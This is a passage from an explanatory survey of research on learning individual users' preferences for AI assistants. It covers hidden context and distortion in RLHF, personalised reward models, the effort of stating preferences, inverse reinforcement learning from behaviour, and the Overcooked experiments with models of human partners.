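The ranking generally matches average utility if individual differences behave like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one topic. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people choose without error and their comparisons are anonymous, no method can recover the average-utility ranking for every population. They also note that under the Borda count, people who understand the system may have reason to misreport their preferences.

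They tested the effect of hidden context on real comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained on both did so for 25.1%.

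Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range shows that people disagree about an answer, but not which users would like it.

### Distortion

People make more mistakes when the difference between two answers is small, so comparisons with errors contain some information about how much people care. Suppose β is 4.6, so that people choose an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 only 1% of the time. The 60% group would then choose X in 61% of comparisons, while the 40% group would choose Y in 99%. X would win 37% of comparisons overall, and RLHF would correctly settle on Y. With only X and Y to compare, the pooled model picks the wrong answer only when β is above about 16.

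This information is incomplete because σ flattens out as the gap between two answers grows. At the same β of 4.6, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 61% to 72%, while widening it from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance only from 98% to 99%.

Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method achieves, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves half the best achievable average utility. That best is set by a single policy for everyone, so distortion measures the loss from bad aggregation and excludes the loss from not personalising. In the X and Y example with a β of 50, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or 1.9.

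Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With a β of 4.6, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The other answers are tied with each other, so they also win half of the comparisons among themselves. No method can therefore tell from the comparisons which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that guesses will almost certainly miss the special one and deliver less than half of the possible average utility.

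Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, when each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is about β/2 when β is large. It is 2.34 at the β of 4.6 and 25 at a β of 50. If each person provides several comparisons, a method could in principle link them and learn who feels strongly. RLHF and many other standard methods don't link a person's comparisons, so the same bound still applies to them.

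Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It compares policies rather than scoring answers, and looks for one, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The permitted policies include the one with the highest average utility, and Gölz and colleagues' proof builds on that fact.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If training can move the assistant any distance from its starting model, RLHF's distortion is always greater than *D* but at most *D* squared, which is 5.5 when β is 4.6. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion. Gölz and colleagues add that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by pooling users' comparisons in the same way, could rank a model first even if it is much less useful on average than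 a lower-ranked one.

The guarantee gets much worse when the assistant has to stay close to its starting model. For example, most people might love answer *c*, mildly like *a* and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority wants only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the assistant can't move far enough from that model to learn to. It has to choose between *a* and *b*, which people rarely compared directly, so their scores depend on how often each one beat *c*. The minority's strong preference gives *b* some wins over *c*, while the majority's mild liking for *a* adds almost none to its total. RLHF can therefore prefer *b* even though *a* is far better on average. In cases like this, distortion grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the developer's choices of the two answers in each pair are correlated.

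*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, is more favourable to RLHF. It attributes the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to produce. When the two match, a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, the best possible up to a constant factor. When they differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. According to the paper's lay summary, RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

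### Worst cases and typical cases

A method with a better worst-case guarantee can do worse for a particular population. With the three answers X, Y and Z, RLHF chooses Y and delivers 0.70. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it chooses X, because X beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and delivers 0.36.

Bounds can also be much more pessimistic than results on ordinary data. Brodkey and colleagues used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They set some respondents aside to help choose groups, which left 3,369. They treated each person's ratings as utilities and generated one error-free comparison per person for training. Error-free comparisons correspond to β rising without limit, and *D* then does the same, so the theory guaranteed nothing. They then took six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise,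 gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they compared the average utility it received with the average it would have received under the best fixed policy for that group.

Nash learning on the whole population had a ratio of 1.28 for the worst-served group, so that group received a little under 80% of what was possible. This loss is noticeable but far from infinite. Serving the four coffees at random did better, with a ratio of 1.12. Compared with random choice, the two methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average utility but lowered utility for several groups.

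Brodkey and colleagues also tested their own method, which learns a separate policy for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights for that user's groups. Its ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.25 for the same algorithm without the group information, so most of the improvement came from knowing the groups. The study was exploratory, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. They also limited how far every policy could depart from random choice, so the ratios might differ for an assistant with a looser limit.

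In theory, the method guarantees every group a distortion no worse than *D*, and close to 1 if the group's members share a favourite answer. But if group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method can't improve on *D*. For the same accuracy, a group containing 1% of users also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group containing 10%. Surveys and usage records are needed to find out how much real users of assistants disagree and whether their disagreements follow such groups.

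### Reward models with a place for the user

Age or expertise can only stand in for what a person wants, and a reward model can instead learn directly from that person's choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a user variable, *z*, which is a short list of numbers that summarises one person's tastes. No one has to decide in advance what the numbers mean. The method works as follows:

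1. An encoder, which is a neural network, takes a few comparisons from one person and estimates a probability distribution over *z*.
2. The reward model receives *z* along with the answer, so the same answer can have different scores for different people.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make each person's choices as probable as possible. A penalty keeps the distribution over *z* close to a common prior unless the comparisons justify moving it.
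4. The developer trains a policy that also receives *z* and produces answers that score well for that value.

The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but the developer needs no other information about that person. Because the encoder produces a distribution, the system can measure the uncertainty in its estimate of a user and select the comparison that would help most for that user to make next.

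Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the model could learn scores on very different scales for different users, which makes it hard to train a single policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues solve this by converting the scores to a bounded scale. They report that, on several datasets with conflicting preferences, their reward models predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than earlier methods. This result measures how well the models predict users' choices. Researchers would still have to test whether users are better off with the resulting assistant.

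Even one comparison can help. In the X and Y example with a β of 4.6, suppose the assistant asks each person to compare X and Y once, then always serves the answer they chose. It will mistakenly serve Y to 39% of the larger group, who lose only 0.1 each, and X to 1% of the smaller group. The average utility is 0.73, so one unreliable comparison achieves about half of the 0.06 gain that full personalisation would add to the best single policy. This works well because the people most likely to choose wrongly lose the least from it.

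A simpler design gives each person their own weights on a shared set of features. For flights, the features might be price and travel time. Suppose the parent from the earlier example chooses a direct flight for €180 over one for €60 with a nine-hour stopover. The parent apparently values those nine hours at more than €120, or about €13 an hour. Three well-chosen comparisons can narrow an initial range of €0 to €80 an hour to a range of €10, if the parent makes no errors. In general, a person with *k* independent weights must provide at least about *k* comparisons, and more if they make errors.

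The features can come from everyone's data, so only the weights have to be learned from the new user. But weights cannot capture a preference about something the features omit, such as a liking for night flights when the model has no feature for departure time. A related approach places answers and users in the same space and predicts that each person will prefer the answers closest to their own ideal point. Gölz and colleagues mention a 2024 framework of this kind that can locate a new user from a few examples.

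Models with a user variable can fail by ignoring it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Poddar and colleagues' method fails this way when each person provides few comparisons and the reward model is very flexible. The model then gives everyone the same scores, as pooled RLHF does. To prevent this, Kim and Kim give each person a fictitious partner who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. A model that ignored the user variable would make the same prediction for both, so it would be wrong about one of them every time. In their experiments, this reduced the problem and improved preference prediction.

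The methods differ in the data they require:

| Method | Data for training | Data from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | Anonymous comparisons | None |
| Policy that depends on groups | One comparison per person, with their groups | Their groups |
| Reward model with a user variable | Several comparisons per person | A few comparisons |
| Weights on shared features | Several comparisons per person | At least about one comparison per weight |

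### The cost of explaining what you want

Users could make all of this unnecessary by telling the assistant what they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models the effort this takes. Each user's preference about how to do a task, such as the ideal length of a summary, is a point on a line, and preferences across users follow a bell curve. The assistant is given this distribution but not the individual user's preference, and it defaults to the average.

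The user can send the assistant a message about their preference. A more precise message takes more effort, in proportion to how much it reduces uncertainty about what they want. The assistant combines the message with information about the population, so a vague message leaves its output close to the default. The user's total loss is the effort plus the misfit, which is the squared distance between the output and their preference. They can also do the task alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort and gives a perfect fit.

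At the settings that Castro and colleagues use to illustrate the model, users choose as follows (distances are in standard deviations, and doing the task alone costs 1.4):

| Distance from the average preference | Best choice | Misfit | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accept the default | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
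| 1.5 | Explain | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Explain | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Do it alone | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

A user's total cost rises steadily with distance from the average, but misfit is greatest for users about 0.87 standard deviations away, who find the default just good enough to accept. Users further out get a better fit because explaining their preferences is worth the effort. About 61% of users accept the default, and the other 39% bear almost three-quarters of the total cost across all users.

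The assistant in this model relies on a sensible default and the user's own words, like the assistant that is claimed to leave people worse off. An assistant that already knew each user's preference would eliminate all these costs, except the cost of learning those preferences. The model therefore supports the claim if its assumptions are fair.

Several of the model's assumptions favour the assistant that relies on the user's words. In the model, users know exactly what they want, know what the default is and choose the best amount of effort, and the assistant interprets every message perfectly. A real user who didn't realise that a better answer was available would accept a bad default more often. On the other hand, the model may exaggerate the effort of stating a preference. "Reply in Italian" conveys an unusual preference completely in three words. The model better fits preferences about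 tone or how much risk to take, which are harder to put into words.

Users can also explain a preference once through custom instructions, which many assistants accept and apply to every later conversation. If one message serves ten similar tasks, the effort per task falls to a tenth. With the same settings, the share of users who accept the default drops from 61% to about a third, and nobody within three standard deviations of the average loses more than about 0.21 per task. Custom instructions could therefore remove most of the disadvantage, as long as the user's preference stays the same across the ten tasks.

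Castro and colleagues also consider an assistant whose training leaves out uncommon preferences. Users with those preferences bear almost all of the loss, because they depend most on being able to steer the assistant. Users with common preferences gain almost nothing, since they would have accepted the default anyway. When everyone uses the assistant, training that slightly over-represents uncommon preferences can increase the population's total utility.

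## Theory: inferring what people want from what they do

An assistant can try to work out a user's unstated preferences from actions such as booking flights, correcting drafts and closing windows. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is, from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates the field to revealed preference in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer.

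Inferred aims need to be more accurate for some uses than for others. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a good driver can use a reward function that does not match the driver's aims, provided the car drives well. An assistant that acts on someone's behalf needs to get that person's aims right.

Every method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The usual one is noisily rational choice, and its general form covers any number of options. If *u*(*c*) is the utility of option *c*, the probability that the person chooses it is

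P(*c*) = e^(β*u*(*c*)) / Σ e^(β*u*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. To infer a preference, the assistant runs the formula backwards with Bayes' rule, the method that earlier turned one past cheap booking into an 87% chance of preferring the cheap fare.

In the flight example, the right fare is worth 20 more than the wrong one. A traveller with a β of 0.07 picks the right fare 80% of the time, and one with a β of 0.23 picks it 99% of the time. No single β fits the travellers described earlier, because those who prefer the cheap fare chose it 90% of the time, while those who prefer to fly direct did so 80% of the time. The formula has no term for the cause of this difference, which was that travellers were sometimes short of money.

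### Corrections, silence and stopping

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the same formula can interpret almost anything a person does around a machine. The designer has to specify the options the person had and what each option would have led to. If someone switches off a robot halfway through a job when they could have left it running, the robot should infer that they prefer the half-finished job to the finished one, and avoid the same mistake next time.

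The options a person had also affect how a machine should interpret their words. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Praise and criticism depend on what the person expected of the robot, so a machine should take those expectations into account. A person's choice of feedback is also evidence of what they want. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have made a small correction probably thinks the whole plan is bad.

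Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, often treat clicks the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that many papers on these systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

Silence is informative only if the person could have objected. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a traveller wants the cheap flight rather than the direct one, and the assistant says it will book the cheap flight unless the traveller objects. Travellers who want the cheap flight never object, and those who want the direct flight object 95% of the time if they read the message. If everyone reads it, silence raises the probability that the traveller wants the cheap flight to 97%, which is enough to book. If only half of them read it, silence raises the probability to just 74%, and the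 assistant should still ask.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get the options wrong, because nobody observes them directly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such errors. In one of its examples, a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate the cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't realise this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. The flight assistant would make a milder version of this mistake if the parent once took a nine-hour stopover because the direct flight was full. It would count that booking as evidence that the parent prefers the cheap fare, when it is no evidence either way.

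### The cost of overrating people's choices

Now suppose the assistant has the right options but assumes that travellers choose the fare they prefer 99% of the time. After seeing one past cheap booking, it calculates a 99% probability that the traveller prefers the cheap fare, so it books without asking and expects a utility of 9.9. Travellers actually choose less reliably, so the true probability is 87% and the true expected utility is 7.4, compared with 8 if it had asked.

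| Past bookings | Assistant's confidence in the cheap fare | True probability | Expected by the assistant | True average | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap | 99% | 87% | 9.9 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Two cheap | Over 99.9% | 97% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Two cheap, one direct | 99% | 79% | 9.9 | 5.8 | 8 |

This assistant averages 7.2 across all travellers with one past booking, whether cheap or direct. An assistant that had no records and asked each traveller would average 8. Information about the user has made the service worse because the assistant misunderstands how people behave.

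With two past bookings, the same misunderstanding does no harm. The assistant books when the two agree and asks when they differ, as an assistant with the correct figures would. With a third booking, the harm returns when two flights were cheap and one was direct, because the assistant is again 99% sure. A wrong behavioural model does harm only where it changes what the assistant does, so a test on users with exactly two past bookings would miss the problem.

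Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of its user can infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. For the flight assistant, the handwritten alternative is the rule "always ask", which does better in two of the table's three rows.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter alone

Watching people for longer to learn how reliable they are can't work without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this by describing a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

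A traveller who books the cheap flight every time may want cheap flights and be good at getting what he wants. He may also want direct flights and reliably pick the wrong one, or want nothing at all and book cheap flights purely out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so observing more bookings can't show which is right. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer can already predict the person perfectly in every situation.

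When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that describes a person's real wants and failings also determines what the person does, so a few extra lines can turn that behaviour into the claim that the person wants exactly what they do and never errs. This degenerate explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest one available. Reversing both the wants and the planner, the part of the program that turns wants into actions, also takes only a few lines, so the theory that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible theory.

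They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation was very short.

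People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The flight example relies on such an assumption. To find out that people who prefer direct flights book cheap flights instead 20% of the time, a developer must first know who prefers direct flights. The developer could ask them, but an answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if people know what they want and answer sincerely. That assumption is reasonable for air fares, but the developer can't prove it from bookings.

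A milder ambiguity remains even when the behavioural model is correct, because people can have different reasons for the same action. A traveller who always flies direct may hate waiting or may fear missing a connection. If an airline offers a stopover with a guaranteed connection, that flight may suit a traveller who fears missing a connection, but not one who hates waiting.

### When small errors stay small

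Some error in the behavioural model is unavoidable, so it matters how quickly such errors turn into errors about what the person wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines the worst case for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behaviour and any margin of error, however small, the paper constructs a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation. Yet the standard method infers this person's reward function with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

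The constructed person is peculiar because they depart from the model at exactly the actions in the record. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that rules such people out, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under the formal version, strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the behavioural model, so halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward error. The condition can fail even in simple cases, such as a navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe.

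The researchers tested how errors in a computer's model of people affect its estimate of what they want. They began with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, then studied ten real players of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The computer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Many players crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. When the computer's model assumed that players were near-perfect pilots, it misplaced the pad. As the researchers moved the model closer to how players really flew, the estimate improved steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

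This is encouraging evidence that modelling behaviour is useful, but the case was easy because the computer had only one number to infer. The researchers also pooled all ten players into a single imitation, so the experiment concerns people in general rather than differences between individuals. They assume in their mathematics that only one reward function fits the data best, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

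The kind of error can matter as much as its size. In the noisily rational formula, β and utility appear only as a product, so an algorithm that assumes twice the true β will, given enough choices, infer utility differences half as large as the real ones. It will still rank every option correctly. That is enough to pick the better of two flights, but not to decide whether the difference between them is large enough to justify asking the user a question.

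An algorithm that misjudges how far ahead people look can infer their preferences in the wrong order. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead and so walks to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. An algorithm that assumes noisily rational choice infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. It would make the same mistake with a traveller who compares fares without considering the later cost of an airport hotel. In the simulations, inference was far worse when the algorithm wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew the type of irrationality, and some types even made inference easier.

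For the most common behavioural models, Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how a person may differ from the model before the inferences become faulty. These conditions hold for every algorithm that uses the model. They doubt anyone will ever build a model with no errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

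### Whether to assume that people are teaching

People sometimes act to inform the assistant, as the paperclip maker did when she made one of each item to show that she was nearly indifferent. An assistant that expects this can learn more from each action, but it can be wrong about whether the person is doing it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to wrongly assume that a person is acting to inform the assistant or to fail to notice when she is.

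In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take either route, while someone who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, its belief falls to one third. If it assumes a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have crossed it. That certainty is unfounded if the person was an ordinary walker.

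Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. In any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. When the robot expects an ordinary person, a teacher by definition does at least as well as an ordinary person would. A robot that expects an ordinary person is also by definition the best partner for one, so expecting a teacher instead cannot raise the payoff.

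They checked this against data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost them points. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while the others also earned the points of a learner who would study their route. The robot that expected teaching did worst with the people who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with the people who were teaching, it did slightly worse than the simpler robot, although that difference was not statistically significant. Its model of teachers came from the research literature and predicted their behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan attribute the result to variation in how much people teach, which hurts the robot that relies on teaching more than it hurts the simpler one.

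They then tried a model that estimated how much each person was teaching. It predicted people's actions better, but the robot's conclusions did not improve. A behavioural model can get better at predicting the many actions that everyone performs alike while getting no better, or even worse, at predicting the few that reveal what someone wants. Measuring how well an assistant predicts its users is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether it has understood them.

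### Impulses and considered preferences

Models of noisily rational choice treat mistakes as random, so they cancel out over many observations. But if people regularly give in to impulses they would rather resist, more data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that aims to maximise its users' utility but can observe only their engagement, meaning how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

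In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a travel assistant follows each holiday idea with another. Each idea takes 2 units of the user's time, and after each one, an impulse to continue keeps the user there with a fixed probability.

| Version | Value of each idea | Chance of continuing | Average ideas viewed | Net utility of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
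| B | 3.5 | 75% | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2.1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| D | 1.9 | 95% | 20 | −2 |

From A to B, engagement and utility rise together, so a developer guided by engagement would do well. From B to C, sessions become two and a half times as long, but most of the benefit disappears. With version D, users who think ahead will not open the assistant, and engagement drops from its highest point to zero. The full model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* also produces long sessions that bring users little utility, and changes that steadily increase engagement until people suddenly quit. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on which features of the content produced it, which a developer cannot tell from engagement figures alone.

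What people choose, what they prefer on reflection and what benefits them can all differ. The student who browses holiday ideas until two in the morning has chosen to continue, though he would rather have stopped at midnight. What people prefer on reflection can also be bad for them, but that is a separate problem that better inference would not solve.

### Inferring the limits along with the goal

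The main response to these difficulties is to model people's limitations explicitly and infer those limitations together with people's goals. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) proposes giving an assistant a generative user model, which simulates how a person with a given goal and given limits would behave. The assistant compares the simulations with what the person does and gives more weight to the combinations of goal and limits that fit best. It can also use the model to predict how the person will react to a suggestion. De Peuter and colleagues favour a theory called computational rationality, which explains apparently irrational behaviour as the best a person can do with limited mental resources and their own understanding of the problem.

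For example, some travellers compare all the fares and others take whatever is at the top of the list. Suppose that half of travellers are of each kind and that 60% of both kinds prefer the cheap fare. Those who compare choose the fare they prefer 90% of the time, and those in a hurry choose the top one 90% of the time. An assistant that knows how the website ordered the fares could then reason as follows:

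| Past bookings | Chance of preferring cheap | Chance of being in a hurry | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, from the top of the list | 73% | 61% | Ask |
| Cheap twice, both from the top | 75% | 62% | Ask |
| Cheap from the top, then cheap from lower down | 93% | 16% | Book cheap |
| Cheap from the top, then direct from the top | 60% | 90% | Ask |

A second cheap booking from the top of the list adds almost nothing, but one from lower down is strong evidence that the traveller prefers cheap fares. In the last row, the assistant has learned only that the traveller is probably in a hurry. Its belief about the preferred fare is back at the original 60%, so it should ask the traveller.

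The calculation works because the list of possible travellers is short. It leaves out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, someone who carefully compares the fares and then books the one they dislike. The designer has to rule that person out because no booking record could. De Peuter and colleagues accept that the assistant can separate goals from limits only as far as the two are identifiable, and only if the user model includes the limits that matter most, though they do not think the model has to be perfect.

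They demonstrated the idea with an assistant that helps someone plan a day trip of up to 12 hours, choosing from 100 sights in a city. The assistant suggests adding or removing one sight, observes what the person does, and updates its model of the person. The model covers how far ahead the person plans, how they judge the walking route and how likely they are to accept a suggestion. In 200 experiments, people with the assistant planned better trips in less time than people without it.

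However, the "people" were simulated, and the researchers drew each one from the assistant's own set of possible user models. The assistant was therefore never tested on a user whose limits fell outside that set. The researchers also compared using the assistant with having no assistance. Testing whether it helps to model users' limits would require a second assistant that made the same kind of suggestions but assumed ordinary noisy rationality.

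The design protects users even when the model is wrong, because the assistant only makes suggestions and the person makes every change. A bad inference then wastes a moment of the user's attention rather than the price of a non-refundable ticket. But people who tend to accept whatever they are shown, like the travellers in a hurry, are less protected.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour modelling people as making good use of limited mental resources. They suggest that this assumption narrows down the possible explanations of behaviour, which a preference for simple explanations does not. They also suggest that it gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which would help with the student's late-night browsing. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of a related proposal, which treats biases as good solutions to problems that human ancestors faced. They consider it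 extremely difficult to carry out, and point out that it assumes people want roughly what would maximise their reproductive success, which they do not.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even an assistant that inferred preferences perfectly would be aiming at the wrong thing. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as they decide, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. The parent prefers direct flights because a toddler suffers on long journeys. An assistant that stores the preference without the reason will keep booking direct flights even when the parent travels alone.

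A utility function also assumes that a person can always compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may rank neither option above the other and yet not consider them equally good. An assistant that fitted a utility function to such a person's behaviour would wrongly conclude that they preferred one option or valued both equally.

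Preferences also change, and it is unclear whether an assistant should then serve the old ones or the new ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels at once, such as wanting dessert and wanting to eat less sugar, and raises the question of which level should take priority. It also argues that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish an assistant that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

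Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet a standard of good assistance, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant would be uncertain about what the user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let the user's values develop, and refuse to harm others. They think developers already do something like this. The people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

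The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues uses their own concessions. They accept that learning a reward function can be appropriate in narrow settings, such as travel planning, where people willingly trade one value against another. Most people can say how much they would pay to avoid an hour's wait at an airport. Some changes of preference also pose no deep problem, because the person has simply learned something. An assistant can handle these by aiming for what the user would want if better informed, such as a fare that includes a suitcase.

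They also write that an assistant trained to a standard of good assistance still has to learn each user's preferences. The standard governs how the assistant uses that knowledge but does not replace it. For example, the assistant can't work out from the standard which of two people asking for a flight to Lisbon has a toddler. If developers applied the standard without learning about individuals, they would create a new default for everyone, with the same problems as any other default.

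This reply works for flights, groceries and most errands people give assistants. It is weaker for someone deciding whether to emigrate, who may have no settled ranking of the options for an assistant to learn. From an accurate user model, the assistant could still learn that this person values both freedom and security and that the choice is hard, but not which country to recommend.

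## Experiments that change only the assistant's model of human behaviour

An assistant that learns by trial and error needs someone to practise with, and real people would run out of patience long before training ended. Developers therefore use a stand-in, such as a copy of the assistant, a program fitted to records of what people did, or a language model told to act like a user. The assistant learns whatever works with the stand-in, so the stand-in becomes its model of human behaviour.

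Researchers can test a model of human behaviour by training similar assistants with different simulated people and comparing how well the assistants work with real people. Most of the evidence supports modelling people in general rather than each person. The assistants could learn about the participants only during the session. Some of the experiments also changed the training method, which makes the effect of the human model harder to isolate.

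### Overcooked

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A player puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, puts it on a plate and delivers it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Because both players have the same known goal, the game tests assumptions about behaviour without involving differences in preference.

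Programs trained against copies of themselves had already beaten experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that this method would work less well for cooperation. If a program has planned for perfect play, an opponent's mistake can only help it, but a partner's mistake hurts them both. In one of their examples, a program makes a move that will earn the team a score of 8 if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner replies badly and the team gets 1, the worst possible score.

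The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games for each. They divided the recordings for each kitchen in two and trained a neural network on each half to predict a person's next move. They used one network as a practice partner and the other as a simulated person for testing. They then trained three kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. The first trained with copies of itself, the second with a changing population of other agents, and the third with the practice partner that imitated people.

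Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Across all the kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the agent trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained with a population (p < 0.01). The advantage was smaller than with simulated people, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real players learned the other agents' habits and worked around them.

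Those habits were often rigid. In one kitchen with two pots, the agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot. It waited for the human to deliver that soup while the human was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the same kind of agent expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often followed the human's choice of route.

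The benefit seemed to depend on how well the network imitated people, and it imitated them very poorly in two of the kitchens. In simulations, a planning program did better when it had an exact model of its simulated partner than when it assumed that partner was perfect. But when it used the model fitted to the other half of the recordings, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

### Realistic partners and varied partners

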